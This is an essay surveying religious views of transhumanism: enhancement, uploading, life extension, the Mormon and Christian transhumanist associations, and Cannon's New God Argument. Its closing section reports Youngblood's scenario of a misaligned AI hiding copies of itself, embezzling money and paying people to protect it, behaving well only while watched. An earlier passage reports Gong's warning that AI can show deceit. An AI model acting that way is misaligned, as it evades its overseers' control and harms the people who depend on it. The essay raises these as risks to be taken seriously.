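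Benson-Tilsen's remedy is to make the technology cheap, legal and available to everyone, with no state policy about who should have children. One critic on the forum replied that Benson-Tilsen won't control how society uses it. The critic expected a country that adopted enhancement to look down on a neighbour that banned it, as groups that believed themselves genetically superior have done before.

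### Perfection and disability

The International Theological Commission is less categorical than the Congregation. It asks how far people may improve their abilities while keeping the good of the human being as the final goal, which implies that some improvement is acceptable. It criticizes an "individualistic and elitist perfectionism", in which actual people are welcome only if they become more perfect and some may seem superfluous.

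The Commission counters with the philosopher Hans Jonas's principle that people should act so that authentically human life can continue on earth. Benson-Tilsen could cite the same principle in support of his own view, because he wants enhancement so that humanity survives. He and the Commission would then have to argue about what "authentically" means. "Individualistic" is also an odd word for people who others hope will save everyone, though "elitist" might fit if only a few could have the treatment.

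Scoring embryos for predicted intelligence gives perfectionism a numerical standard. The Commission's paragraph on disability doesn't discuss embryos, but it is relevant here. In it, the theologians present the voice of people with disabilities as a challenge to a "culture of waste" in some transhumanist arguments. They don't believe that God directly wills congenital disabilities, but they hold that dependence and vulnerability belong to every human life, and that a disability can be an occasion for "good, wisdom and beauty". Parents who reject an embryo because of its predicted intelligence make their welcome conditional on intelligence, and people with intellectual disabilities may reasonably question whether they are welcome too.

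The disability objection is much stronger against selecting embryos than against treating a child or cleaning up her surroundings. A commenter on *New cause area* suggested that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that works to remove lead from paint, can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Hardly anyone thinks this demeans people whom lead has already harmed, because it helps whichever children are born instead of choosing among them. Benson-Tilsen agreed that removing lead sounded like an excellent cause, but answered that this can be done only once and that humanity particularly needs more people of exceptional ability.

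### Is the world short of intelligence?

Many religious critics would say that humanity needs other things more than intelligence. The International Theological Commission writes that humanity needs above all a solidarity that cares for everyone, and fears that transhumanism could become a "mass distraction" from urgent problems. Aristotle made the point more exactly by distinguishing cleverness, the ability to reach whatever goal one has, from practical wisdom, which also requires good goals. Aquinas followed him. The distinction is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but it concerns people and is more than two thousand years older.

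Making people more intelligent may not help them control AI, because the people building dangerous AI aren't stupid. Some of them accept that it could kill everyone but carry on, since they expect a rival to build it otherwise. A more intelligent person in the same race would have the same reason to continue.

Benson-Tilsen replies that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks, and that even good values depend on understanding. He is partly right, since someone who doesn't grasp how fast an epidemic grows will make poor decisions about it, however kind she is. But understanding doesn't reliably bring self-knowledge. The psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability were just as inclined to think themselves less biased than others, and if anything slightly more so. This counts against the hope that more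 intelligence would stop people from fooling themselves, although the subjects were within the normal range, so the result can't show how someone far beyond it would behave.

In his *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen grants that wisdom, sanity and philosophical insight are probably harder to raise than intelligence. He answers that if enough parents use the technology, some of the resulting people should by chance have these qualities as well as high intelligence. That may work, but it leaves the quality the critics care about most to luck and a good upbringing. Another commenter on the forum proposed making free cognitive enhancement conditional on a voluntary moral upgrade, which brings back Peters's problem that sinners would have to design the upgrade.

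### If adults volunteer

Several of these objections would not apply to informed adults who took a drug, a gene therapy or an implant. Enhancing them would destroy no embryos, and nobody would have created them for a purpose. They could weigh the risks for themselves and start work without a 25-year wait. Their colleagues would also know their character. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers to start out visibly altruistic, which no embryo can be.

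The Catholic ruling would still cover a genetic treatment, because it concerns any genetic engineering that isn't meant to cure, but it wouldn't cover a drug or an implant. The argument about imposing one's will on others would be much weaker. Unequal access and perfectionism would remain problems. A researcher whose colleagues had all taken the treatment might not feel free to refuse it, and it might not make her any wiser.

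No such treatment for adults exists. Benson-Tilsen writes that he would probably drop his own work to join a programme to develop one on the scale of the Manhattan Project, if there were one. For now he concentrates on the genes of future children, because that is where the data are. Religious critics object most to this approach.

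## Do Orthodox, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist thinkers object too?

Catholics and Protestants wrote most of the religious objections considered so far. Many Orthodox, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist thinkers object too, but their premises differ and sometimes conflict. Orthodox theologians believe that God calls people to become godlike, and object that transhumanists pursue this in the wrong way. The most prominent Jewish critic thinks people should not try to become godlike at all. Muslim jurists tend to ask whether a procedure treats the body or alters it, while Buddhists focus on people's motives for wanting it.

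### Orthodoxy: the right end by the wrong means

Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop of Alexandria, wrote that God became man so that man might become god. Orthodox Christians understand salvation as this sharing in God's life, which they call theosis. An Orthodox critic therefore can't blame transhumanists for wanting to live for ever or to be more than they are now, because she hopes for both.

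She objects to the source of the change. In the fourteenth century, Gregory Palamas distinguished God's essence, which no creature can share, from God's energies, meaning God's own activity, which creatures can share. The energies are uncreated, whereas everything an engineer makes is part of creation. On this view, making a mind run a thousand times faster would improve it as a creature but bring it no nearer to sharing God's life.

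Brandon Gallaher (2019), a theologian at the University of Exeter, contrasts "Godmanhood" with "Mangodhood", terms he takes from Russian religious thinkers of a century ago. In the first, people receive a share in God's life by grace, while in the second they try to make gods of themselves. His article, *Godmanhood vs Mangodhood*, opens with the sentence "Transhumanism is Satanic", which he says he means literally. The charge has some basis, because the serpent in Eden also offered people a likeness to God. In Orthodox teaching, God wanted them to have that likeness, but not in that way. The charge is little help, though, to someone deciding about a particular implant.

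Orthodox Christians have their own version of endless progress. The Greek Herald's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Orthodox vision of the human person* points to Gregory of Nyssa, who taught in the fourth century that growth in holiness never stops, because God is infinite. This resembles More's principle that intelligence should transcend its limits for ever, but for Gregory people grow closer to God, which does not require their faculties to expand.

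The body matters because of how theosis is supposed to happen. *Technological Eschaton Versus Cosmic Transfiguration* (Țăran, 2026) begins with Gregory of Nazianzus's maxim that what Christ did not take on, he did not heal. Gregory was arguing against an opponent who denied that Christ had a human mind, but the reasoning works equally well for the body. If God took on a human body to heal human beings, the body is part of what he is saving. Christ kept his body after the resurrection, with its wounds, and ate fish. At the Transfiguration, the disciples saw uncreated light shining from his body. Believers receive Christ's body in the Eucharist, which Ignatius of Antioch called the medicine of immortality.

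Țăran extends this to matter in general. Paul writes in Romans that the whole creation groans as it waits for freedom from decay, and Orthodox theologians conclude that God will transform the physical world rather than discard it. An uploaded mind would have left behind the matter God was going to transform. This objection is stronger than the Catholic claim that the body is essential to the person, because it would hold even if an upload were the same person.

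The same premises allow many technologies. Țăran asks whether a device serves the embodied person or is meant to replace the body as if it were a platform. By that test he accepts an implant that restores speech, an artificial heart, and gene therapy for a lethal mutation. He says he objects mainly to uploading and similar schemes, and that transhumanists who value the body are not Gnostics. A drug that kept people healthy to age 200 would seem to pass, although he doesn't discuss one.

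Țăran is a doctoral candidate in Romania and Gallaher is an academic, so neither speaks for a church. The Russian Orthodox bishops came closer to an official position with their *Bases of the Social Concept* in 2000. They welcomed treatment for hereditary disease but said that genetic intervention should not aim to improve the human race artificially. Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew, the most senior Orthodox bishop, warned in May 2025 of an "impending robotocracy" (Newsday, 2025), but he was talking about AI and automation. Orthodox premises do not always lead to caution, since Fyodorov drew his plan to resurrect the dead from the same faith.

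### Judaism: imitating God without becoming God

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought at Arizona State University, rejects the goal as well as the means. In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 6. Jewish?* (2023), she says that most forms of Judaism keep God and human beings firmly apart, so people should imitate God but not try to be God. She notes exceptions among Jewish mystics and in the ancient writings about Enoch. Orthodox Christians may agree with her about uploading, but their doctrine of theosis conflicts with such a firm separation between God and human beings.

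She also accuses transhumanists of idolatry, because they expect a human invention to save them. Her most distinctive objection is that Jews value life itself, which includes birth, growing up, ageing and death. She therefore sees a "crusade against death" as an attack on part of what makes human life good. She calls radical life extension misguided "and even offensive", and predicts that it would bring more war, boredom and emptiness to a crowded planet. She dismisses uploading as incoherent, since being herself requires a body.

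The Dayton Jewish Observer's *A work in progress* (2026) supports Tirosh-Samuelson's view, reading the stories of Eden and Babel as warnings to people who refuse to accept human limits. But she insists that she offers only her own understanding of the tradition, and that other Jews might be more open to transhumanism.

Some Jewish thinkers are open to at least parts of transhumanism. Elliot Dorff, a Conservative rabbi and bioethicist, titled his 2009 essay on radical life extension "Becoming Yet More Like God", which reverses Tirosh-Samuelson's first objection. Byron Sherwin, in *Golems Among Us* (2004), argued that people act as God's partners when they improve creation, and he used the legend of the golem, an artificial man made of clay, to think about biotechnology. In the best-known version of the legend, the golem runs amok and the rabbi who made it has to deactivate it. A Jew who follows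 Sherwin can therefore approve of making powerful things and still worry about controlling them.

A story about Rabbi Akiva, who lived in the second century, supports their side. A Roman governor asks him whose works are finer, God's or man's. Akiva says man's, and shows him ears of wheat and some cakes as proof. The governor was leading up to a question about circumcision, and Akiva's point is that God leaves some things, including the body, for people to finish. The story doesn't establish how much change is too much, but it contradicts the idea that a body is best left as it was at birth.

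Jewish law requires people to break almost any commandment to save a life, and Jews traditionally wish one another 120 years, the age at which Moses died with his sight and vigour intact. Neither implies a wish to live for 1,400 years. Religion Dispatches' *The Immorality of Immortality* reports that most Jewish legal thinkers and ethicists welcome scientific research, provided that religious values govern its means and ends. By that account, Tirosh-Samuelson is probably unusual among them in her hostility to life extension but typical in refusing to look to science for salvation.

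Unlike most religious critics, she has applied her argument to AI. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*, a 2026 exchange in Peters's newsletter, she calls AI the "major accomplishment" of transhumanism and asks governments to regulate it carefully. Arvin Gouw replies that she conflates AI with enhancement and posthumanism, when an AI that helps doctors diagnose cancer replaces nobody. He also points out that she accuses transhumanists of believing in inevitable progress while she describes a decline that is almost as inevitable. Her history is also too simple, because people with no transhumanist aims did much of the work on AI. But the harms she lists, such as surveillance and lost jobs, would be reasons to regulate AI no matter who had built it.

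### Islam: treatment and alteration

In the Qur'an, Satan vows to lead people astray by commanding them to slit the ears of cattle and to alter God's creation (4:119). Read broadly, the verse would condemn almost any enhancement. Muslims often connect it with 30:30, which tells believers to keep to the *fitra*, the disposition in which God created humanity, and adds that there is no altering God's creation. According to a well-known saying of Muhammad, every child is born with this disposition, before its parents raise it in another religion.

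The argument from *fitra* is that God made human nature fit for knowing and serving him, so redesigning it may damage the capacity that matters most. The argument is mainly about people's relation to God, and only secondarily about anatomy. The commentator al-Tabari (d. 923) preferred to read "God's creation" in Qur'an 4:119 as God's religion, and treated forbidden changes to the body as one kind of disobedience among others. Another saying lists circumcision and trimming the nails among the practices of the *fitra*, so following the *fitra* can't mean leaving the body untouched. On this understanding, a device that dulled a person's conscience would be more troubling than one that improved their hearing.

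Muslim jurists have had to decide in practice which changes to the body are allowed. Muhammad is said to have cursed women who tattooed others or filed gaps between their teeth "for beauty", altering God's creation. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century jurist, took "for beauty" to mean that the ban didn't cover filing a tooth to treat it or correct a defect. Jurists also cite the case of Arfaja, who lost his nose in battle. When his silver replacement festered, Muhammad told him to wear a gold one, although Muslim men don't normally wear gold.

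Modern councils reason in the same way. In 2007 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy permitted surgery to repair injuries and congenital defects, but not to change a normal appearance merely because someone wants it changed. In 1998 the Muslim World League's council of jurists accepted genetic engineering to prevent or treat disease but forbade its use to improve the human race. That ruling would forbid Benson-Tilsen's plan for genetically enhanced children. A memory drug is harder to judge because its effects wear off. Some classical jurists thought the ban covered only lasting changes and allowed kohl around the eyes, which washes off. These councils have wide influence among Sunni Muslims, but no Muslim has to accept their rulings as final.

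*Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Ahmed Khater*, from the same newsletter, presents a Muslim scholar's objection that uses neither verse. Khater, who teaches Islamic studies in Berkeley, writes that Islamic law doesn't oppose enhancement as such, even enhancement that increases human abilities. He opposes creating a posthuman species, and the claim that such a species or a machine should have the same moral and legal status as a human being. Classical jurists worked out who should pay when a trained animal, a hired worker or a doctor caused harm, and Khater would use their rules to hold designers, owners and regulators responsible for what an AI does, even when it acts autonomously.

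Long life raises a separate difficulty, because the Qur'an teaches that every soul will taste death. Aisha Musa, whose argument Patheos summarises, answers that the universe itself will end, so even people who never aged would die eventually. In a less encouraging saying, Muhammad told people to seek treatment because God has provided a remedy for every disease except old age.

Many early Muslim theologians would have thought uploading was based on a mistake about what a person is. According to Canopy Forum's *What distinguishes humans from AI robots*, most of them believed the human self was bodily and denied that a soul could exist on its own as the person's essence. This view prevailed until about the end of the eleventh century, so later Muslims can't simply assume it.

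Another objection is political and does not depend on whether Muslim jurists approve of the technology. Roy Jackson, a British philosopher of religion, has proposed that Islamic thought could contribute to the transhumanist goal of a posthuman successor. *Muslim, Not Supermuslim* (2024) draws on critical race theory and decolonial thought to argue that doing so would assimilate Muslims into somebody else's project.

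### Buddhism: who wants to live for ever?

Buddhists can defend transhumanism more easily because they believe in no creator whose design it might spoil. James Hughes, a former Buddhist monk, was secretary of the World Transhumanist Association. In *Cyborg Buddha*, a 2010 interview with Richard Eskow for the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, he said he wants to live until he is enlightened enough not to mind dying, which he expects to take a long time. Another hundred years of life would also give someone committed to serving others more time to do so.

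Hughes thinks that the Buddhist teaching of non-self removes a common worry about enhancement. People who refuse psychiatric drugs often say they wouldn't be themselves on them, while others say they are themselves only when they take them. Hughes replies that neither condition is the true self, because there isn't one. He admits that the same teaching counts against transhumanists who picture themselves still dancing in artificial bodies at the end of the universe, since they misunderstand what the self is.

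Michael LaTorra, a Zen priest who has signed up for cryonics, thinks technology could help people practice Buddhism. In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 7* (2023), he says that Buddhists and transhumanists both begin from suffering, but Buddhists seek contentment by renouncing desires and transhumanists by fulfilling them. If technology gave everyone health and plenty, he argues, ordinary people would have the free time to meditate that monks have now. He says they would still need teachers, and he doubts that anyone could build a machine that produces enlightenment.

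Peters, who interviewed LaTorra, asks what has become of detachment. In the traditional life of the Buddha, Siddhartha was a young prince with health, wealth and leisure, and he left the palace only after he had seen an old man, a sick man and a corpse. In LaTorra's future, people might rarely see the old age, sickness and death that led Siddhartha to leave.

In *Personal Immortality in Transhumanism and Ancient Indian Philosophy* (2017), Adam Buben, a philosopher at Leiden, finds a deeper conflict. He explains that early Buddhists compared a series of lives to candles, each of which lights the next before going out, so that only the burning passes on. They taught that suffering comes from craving, including attachment to a self that is only a changing collection of bodily states, feelings and thoughts. A person who longs to preserve that collection strengthens the cause of her own suffering.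 Buben stresses that the problem is the longing, so someone who had stopped caring whether she continued could live for a thousand years without going against anything the Buddha taught.

The candle image also makes uploading less puzzling for Buddhists than for Christians. One flame can light two others, and nobody needs to ask which of them is the original. Parfit, who thought that identity doesn't matter, recognised that the Buddha would have agreed with him. A Buddhist would ask the volunteer why she is so anxious to have a successor. Buddhistdoor's *To Keep or Not to Keep* adds the fear that an android or a program that never died might be stuck in samsara, the cycle of birth and death that Buddhists hope to leave.

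Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher in Bangkok, uses the point about craving to judge enhancement by its motive. Hongladarom (2015), in *A Buddhist Perspective on Human Enhancement and Extension of Human Lifespan*, argues that neither enhancement nor a longer life is wrong in itself. Seeking to be stronger, cleverer or longer-lived is unwholesome if the motive is to serve the ego, and good if it is the welfare of others. Mixed motives make the act partly good and partly bad. He would even allow half-machine soldiers if their makers' purpose was to save humanity from devastation.

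Hongladarom wasn't writing about AI, but his rule has clear implications for it. Under this rule, it would be acceptable for an adult to take an experimental treatment to help make AI safe, but wrong for a developer to rush the launch of a superintelligence for fear of dying before it could extend his own life by centuries. The rule is much less useful to a regulator, who can't see motives and has to deal with people who misdescribe them.

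Hongladarom relies on teachings that the main Buddhist schools share, while Hughes and LaTorra are Americans who have both held office in transhumanist organisations. Hughes has cited the Dalai Lama's remark that a machine might host a human consciousness, but Buben cautions that the Dalai Lama's views on such things are more complicated.

The table below gives the positions of these writers and councils, which many of their fellow believers would dispute. Few of the writers and councils rank the four transhumanist proposals, so the last column is partly inferred from what they say.

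| Tradition | Main objection | What it permits | Proposal it most opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Orthodoxy | Transhumanists seek to become godlike without God's grace, and some would discard the body God means to transform | Medicine, prostheses and implants that serve the embodied person | Uploading |
| Judaism (Tirosh-Samuelson) | People should imitate God, not become God, and mortality is part of a good human life | Technology that improves health; Dorff and Sherwin are more open | Radical life extension |
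| Islam | People may not alter God's creation without need, and only human beings are morally accountable | Treatment and repair; for Khater, some enhancement too | Cognitive enhancement, if it permanently changes a healthy body or its genes |
| Buddhism | Wanting to preserve or enlarge the self is a form of craving | Any of the technologies, if the motive is to help others | Radical life extension for one's own sake |

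## Why do some Christians and Mormons embrace transhumanism?

Some believers go beyond accepting particular technologies and call themselves transhumanists. They usually say their religion led them to it, because they believe that using machines to heal the sick or delay death is God's work. Members of two small American groups, the Mormon Transhumanist Association and the interdenominational Christian Transhumanist Association, have argued this most fully. They cite the Russian librarian Nikolai Fedorov and the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who reached similar conclusions long before people worried about superintelligence.

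### Fyodorov and Teilhard

Fyodorov based his plan to raise the dead on a distinction between two Russian words, *voskresenie* (resurrection) and *voskreshenie* (raising the dead). As Dobieszewski explains, Fyodorov thought that Christ's own resurrection, which came from the bond between the Father and the Son, was as far beyond human power as creating a world from nothing. But Christ also raised Lazarus from the dead, and Fyodorov believed the risen Christ was calling people to do the same for their ancestors.

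In *Nikolai Fyodorov on Resurrection*, a selection from his main work, Fyodorov calls religion "the universal prayer of all the living in the face of suffering and death". He believed people first had to learn to control nature, which he considered obedience to the biblical command to rule the earth. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)*, he thought history could become a "work of salvation", and that whether everyone was saved in the end depended on what people did.

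Fyodorov cared more about the dead than about prolonging his own life, so calling his plan selfish would be unfair. But it seems to make God's promise to raise the dead depend on human success. He answered that if people failed, God would raise the dead without them, but in judgement.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin put his hope in evolution. He argued that consciousness deepens as matter becomes more complex, and that human minds now form a thinking layer around the planet, which he called the noosphere. He believed that as people communicate more closely, their minds draw together until they unite at the "Omega Point" without losing their individuality. He identified Omega with Christ and thought it had to exist already, because it could not draw people towards it if they still had to build it.

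The Christian Transhumanist Association credits Teilhard with anticipating the internet and the Singularity, and with inspiring secular transhumanism through his friendship with Julian Huxley. The claim about Huxley goes too far, because Huxley was already writing about humanity controlling its own evolution in the 1920s, some twenty years before the two met. Teilhard's Church superiors removed him from a teaching post in Paris in the 1920s after he questioned the usual account of original sin, and in 1962 the Vatican warned Catholics of serious errors in his books.

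### Two associations

Lincoln Cannon, Carl Youngblood and others founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006. Cannon was its president for the first ten years, and Youngblood has been president since 2021. The association's *About Us* now lists 1,268 members. Cannon (2014), in *What is a Mormon Transhumanist?*, reported 379 at the end of 2013, of whom only 30 were voting members, who gave money or practical help. The larger total therefore probably includes many people who have done little more than sign up. Not all members are believers, as The Millennial Star's *The Mormon Transhumanist Association* cites older figures in which 73 per cent were Latter-day Saints and 73 per cent were theists.

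Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association must support its *Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation* (2006), though they may interpret it differently. It describes them as disciples who want to become "compassionate creators", as Jesus was. It also describes science and technology as "among the means ordained of God" for achieving immortality and resurrection and creating new worlds, apassage quoted in the association's *What is the purpose of Mormon Transhumanism?*. Members also accept a duty to prepare for the risks of future technology.

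The association holds monthly meetings and an annual conference. One of its projects, Project Lazarus, resembles Fyodorov's ideas and uses genealogy, genomics and cryonics to preserve the memory of the dead. Another, the Advent Clock, tracks how close humanity is to becoming superhuman.

The Christian Transhumanist Association began in July 2013, when Micah Redding, a software developer, published a call for interest and 24 people responded. Tennessee recognised it as an organisation in 2014. About 14 people became founding members the next year, including Cannon and Youngblood, so the two associations are not entirely independent. The Christian association's first chair, Christopher Benek, wrote in *Letter from Our Board Chair* that he had wanted a "visible alternative to secular transhumanism". Both associations are nevertheless affiliates of Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist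 Association. The Christian group held conferences in Nashville in 2018 and 2019, and Redding still leads it.

### Why Mormon teaching suits the idea

Joseph Smith, who founded the Latter-day Saint movement in 1830, taught things about God that most other Christians reject. In *Doctrine and Covenants 130*, part of a book of revelations and instructions that The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints accepts as scripture, he says that God the Father has a body of flesh and bones "as tangible as man's". *Doctrine and Covenants 131* adds that all spirit is matter, only finer than the kind people can see. BYU's *Becoming Like God*, an essay on the church's teaching, says that God organised the universe out of elements that had always existed. It also quotes a couplet by Lorenzo Snow, the church's fifth president, which ends "As God now is, man may be."

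These teachings remove several obstacles that other Christians face. Orthodox Christians also expect to become godlike, but not through anything an engineer could make. Latter-day Saints believe that people are literally God's children and can grow into beings like him. *Algorithmic Advent* (Youngblood, 2023) describes a God who lives within the universe, obeys its laws, and achieves his purposes by knowing those laws extremely well. Youngblood is willing to call that technology. On this view, a miracle is an event that people do not yet understand or cannot yet repeat.

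Cannon has tried to show that Mormonism requires transhumanism. The Good Men Project's *If you’re a Mormon, you should be a transhumanist* sets out his reasoning. His premises are that God wants people to use the means he has ordained to take part in his work, that science and technology are among those means, and that God's work is to help people attain godhood, which includes having a glorified, immortal body. Cannon concludes that God wants people to use science and technology to attain godhood.

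The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because God might have ordained ploughs to feed people and vaccines to protect them without intending either as a means to godhood. The church's essay says people become like God only through Christ's Atonement, which requires faith, repentance, baptism and lifelong obedience. Cannon could reply that people also need technology, but he would have to show that from some other source.

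Mormon teaching also supports keeping the body healthy for centuries more than it supports uploading the mind to a computer. Smith taught that spirit and matter must be "inseparably connected" for anyone to have a fullness of joy.

### The New God Argument

Cannon's best-known contribution is an argument for faith in God that he and Joseph West first formulated in 2008. Cannon (2026), in *New God Argument Version 4.0*, says that it does not prove God exists. He wants to show that anyone who trusts in humanity's superhuman future should also trust in something that may qualify as God. The argument has five premises:

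1. **Courage:** humanity probably will not die out before it becomes a superhuman civilisation.
2. **Alignment:** either humanity probably will die out first, or it will probably centralise power once it is superhuman, or superhuman civilisations are probably more compassionate than we are.
3. **Decentralisation:** humanity, once superhuman, will probably decentralise power.
4. **Simulation:** either humanity probably will die out first, or it will probably not create many worlds that emulate its own evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilisation probably created our world.
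5. **Fecundity:** humanity, once superhuman, will probably create many such worlds.

Cannon uses the first three premises to rule out extinction and centralised power, and concludes that superhuman civilisations are probably more compassionate than we are. He concludes from the first, fourth and fifth premises that one of these civilisations probably created our world. He calls the two conclusions together the God Conclusion.

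Two conclusions that are each probable may not be probable together. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 49 per cent. Also, even if most superhuman civilisations are compassionate, the one that made our world might be an exception.

The second premise depends on Cannon's claim that decentralised power, at a superhuman level, would require so much cooperation that nobody could tell the cooperation from compassion. Powerful groups do sometimes cooperate because none of them can dominate the rest, but they can do so without compassion, as when fear of retaliation keeps the peace between nuclear powers. European governments in the late nineteenth century kept a rough balance of power among themselves while they divided up Africa, and the balance did not help Africans. People living in a world made by a superhuman civilisation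 would be in a far weaker position than Africans were.

An early version of the argument came closer to resolving this difficulty. In that version, a civilisation that created our world would treat us at least as well as it expected its own creator to treat it. This might appeal to a civilisation with a conscience, but a selfish one would have little reason to behave better unless it believed that its own creator was watching and would respond.

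The simulation premise generalises an argument that Bostrom published in 2003. If advanced civilisations run many simulations of their ancestors, simulated people will vastly outnumber the original people, so anyone with experiences like ours is probably simulated. This assumes that simulated people would be conscious, which critics of uploading deny. The premise also conflicts with Cannon's supposition that our descendants will be more compassionate than we are, because a more compassionate civilisation would surely hesitate to create many worlds with a history like ours, which includes plague and genocide.

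Mormons explain suffering by saying that God placed people in a dangerous world so that they could learn to choose good freely. Perhaps this is the only way to produce compassionate creators. Believers have long given this explanation, but Cannon needs it to justify repeating the suffering many times.

The courage premise raises a different problem. Cannon admits that it may be false and offers practical and moral reasons for trusting it. The philosopher William James, whom the Mormon association cites with approval, described a mountaineer who has to leap across a gap and is more likely to succeed if he believes he can. Believing that humanity will survive might likewise help it survive. But confidence about the future isn't evidence about the past, and Cannon needs it to support a claim about who made our world.

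Youngblood gives a simpler version based on Robin Hanson's idea of the "Great Filter", the barriers that stop life from developing into an advanced civilisation. He argues that anyone who denies that more advanced civilisations exist is in effect predicting humanity's extinction. This would be true only if the hardest barriers still lay ahead. If the nearly impossible step was the origin of life or of complex cells, humanity could be alone and still have a long future.

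Many believers would also deny that the argument leads to God. A Catholic would regard a civilisation that arose within a universe as a creature, however powerful. Latter-day Saints can accept more of the argument, since they believe God organised existing matter, but they worship a particular Father and trust in Christ, neither of whom appears in the premises.

### What the Latter-day Saint church says about AI

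Cannon's Mormon Transhumanist Association is not part of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as an independent non-profit and says the church has no official position on transhumanism or the association's work. But most members come from a Mormon background.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' own guidance on AI is mostly practical. *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tells members they may use AI for research, editing and translation, but that it cannot replace divine inspiration or real relationships. The guidance also says local leaders should not rely on AI for medical, legal or financial advice to members.

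In a speech in Rome, *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Gerrit Gong (2025), one of the church's twelve apostles, warned that companies and countries were racing to build artificial general intelligence while power became concentrated among very few people. He also said that nobody fully understands how AI systems represent the world, and that they can show deceit and "a will to power". Many AI safety researchers share these worries, although Gong didn't discuss human extinction. He is helping to organise tests of whether AI systems describe religions accurately and respectfully. In *AI is not value–neutral*, Gong (2026) argued that a small group should not decide which moral values companies build into AI.

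Cannon admires Gong but draws conclusions that Gong does not. In *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon (2025) comments on an earlier speech in which Gong said that people can create AI but AI cannot create God. Cannon infers that humanity is to AI as God is to humanity. He calls AI systems our "spirit children" and writes that AI "should become God with us". In Rome, Gong said that AI "is not and cannot be God" and reported that the church warns its members against treating AI as human. He also said that human efforts to reach heaven always fail. Cannon's association, by contrast, quotes Brigham Young, Smith's successor, who said that people will enjoy only the kingdom they have laboured to make.

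### Redding's case

Christian transhumanists outside Mormonism can't appeal to an embodied God, so they start from what God asks people to do. According to the founding statements of Redding's Christian Transhumanist Association, humans are creatures who create, and Christ charges them with "healing, feeding, and restoring life", so medicine and engineering are ways of obeying him. *The Christian Transhumanist Affirmation* calls science and technology "a natural outgrowth of being created in the image of God". Members commit to working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice and death, guided by Jesus's commands to love God and one's neighbour.

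The association's first major gift, in 2015, was $1,200 for a project that provides warmers for newborn babies. Hardly any Christian would object to that, and the Affirmation explains why a believer would do it. But the same commitment to work against death could also cover cryonics or a drug that kept healthy people alive for 500 years, and a command to heal the sick doesn't obviously extend that far. Redding has said that transhumanism challenges Christians to develop "a deeper theology of technology", according to Religion News Service's *Should we live to be 500?*. Such a theology would need to include either a limit on healing or a reason for not having one.

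### Critics and replies

Russell Moore, then the Southern Baptist Convention's chief spokesman on ethics, compared Christian transhumanists to "a carnivorous vegan society". According to Ashcraft's *'Christian transhumanist' engages scientists about the future*, Moore's reason was that scripture tells people how to overcome death and that their own technology cannot do it. Winyard argues in *Transhumanism* that transhumanists want to overthrow the moral and physical limits that God set for his creatures. He finds their view of salvation markedly different from the Bible's, and he counts the Christian association's Affirmation among the things that have gone wrong.

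One complaint about the Affirmation is that "transformation" has two meanings in it. Paul tells the Romans to be transformed by the renewal of their minds, and he tells the Philippians that Christ will transform their bodies. Transhumanists use the word for what a laboratory might do to a brain or an ageing body. A Christian and a secular transhumanist could therefore both agree with the Affirmation when it speaks of "the transformation and renewal of creation including humanity", while hoping for different things.

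When the Christian Transhumanist Association announced *The Christian Transhumanist Affirmation*, it said it was aiming for an "open-ended expression" of its spirit, not "legalistic agreement". That is a reasonable way to start a conversation among people from many churches, but it doesn't settle what they are agreeing to.

The charge that these groups expect technology to save people applies more directly to the Mormon association, because its members list resurrection among the things technology may help achieve. The association replies that resurrection is Christ's gift to everyone and that people help deliver it. This idea has precedents in Mormonism. Latter-day Saints already perform baptisms and other rites on behalf of the dead, and Brigham Young taught that each person would be resurrected by someone else under God's direction.

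A critic can still ask whether God would raise the dead if the technology never worked. If he would, resurrection does not require technology. If he would not, a gift that Christ promised to everyone depends on a research programme succeeding. Mormon transhumanists could reply that God has other helpers, perhaps people he raised long ago. That reply protects the promise but makes human research much less important.

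Critics also object to the lack of any account of sin and the cross. The Christian Affirmation doesn't mention sin, the cross or grace. The Mormon association does discuss the Atonement, but understands it as an invitation to join Christ in reconciling people, and "not a transaction" that removes the need for human effort. Most evangelicals would say that this leaves out the main point, because they believe Christ did something on the cross that nobody else could do or share in.

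The Mormon group takes human wickedness more seriously than this criticism suggests. It cites a verse of scripture warning that almost everyone who gains a little authority begins to abuse it, and argues that technological power should therefore be spread widely. That is a sensible political response to sin, although it doesn't cure the people who receive the power. Youngblood hopes that technology may one day help make people more patient and loving, but Peters's question about who would design the treatment applies here too.

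As for pride, the Mormon association says the real hubris is thinking that present human beings are the end of God's creation. Most critics don't think that, since they expect God to transform people.

### Do they share AI safety's fears?

In 2023, Youngblood described misaligned AI as an existential risk and explained how a system might hide copies of itself, embezzle money or pay people to protect it before anyone noticed. He compared the problem to his dog, which stays off the couch while the family is home and climbs onto it when they leave. Training had taught the dog what its owners disliked without changing what it wanted.

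He also doubts that the Singularity is desirable. He argues that if nobody can predict or steer what happens after it, people will have lost the agency that God meant them to have. Whether AI kept them as pets or killed them, they would stop progressing, which he calls a form of damnation. He proposes that people merge gradually with their machines. This is Musk's solution with a religious reason, and it has the same weaknesses.

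The association's current material is more hopeful. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it says it takes existential risk as seriously as effective altruists and rationalists do, but it also sells art meant to counter "doomerism". Youngblood had argued that even if failure seemed inevitable, people would do better to reject that belief, because accepting it would stop them trying. This is good advice against despair, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, whose pessimism about superintelligence is why he tries to stop people from building it.

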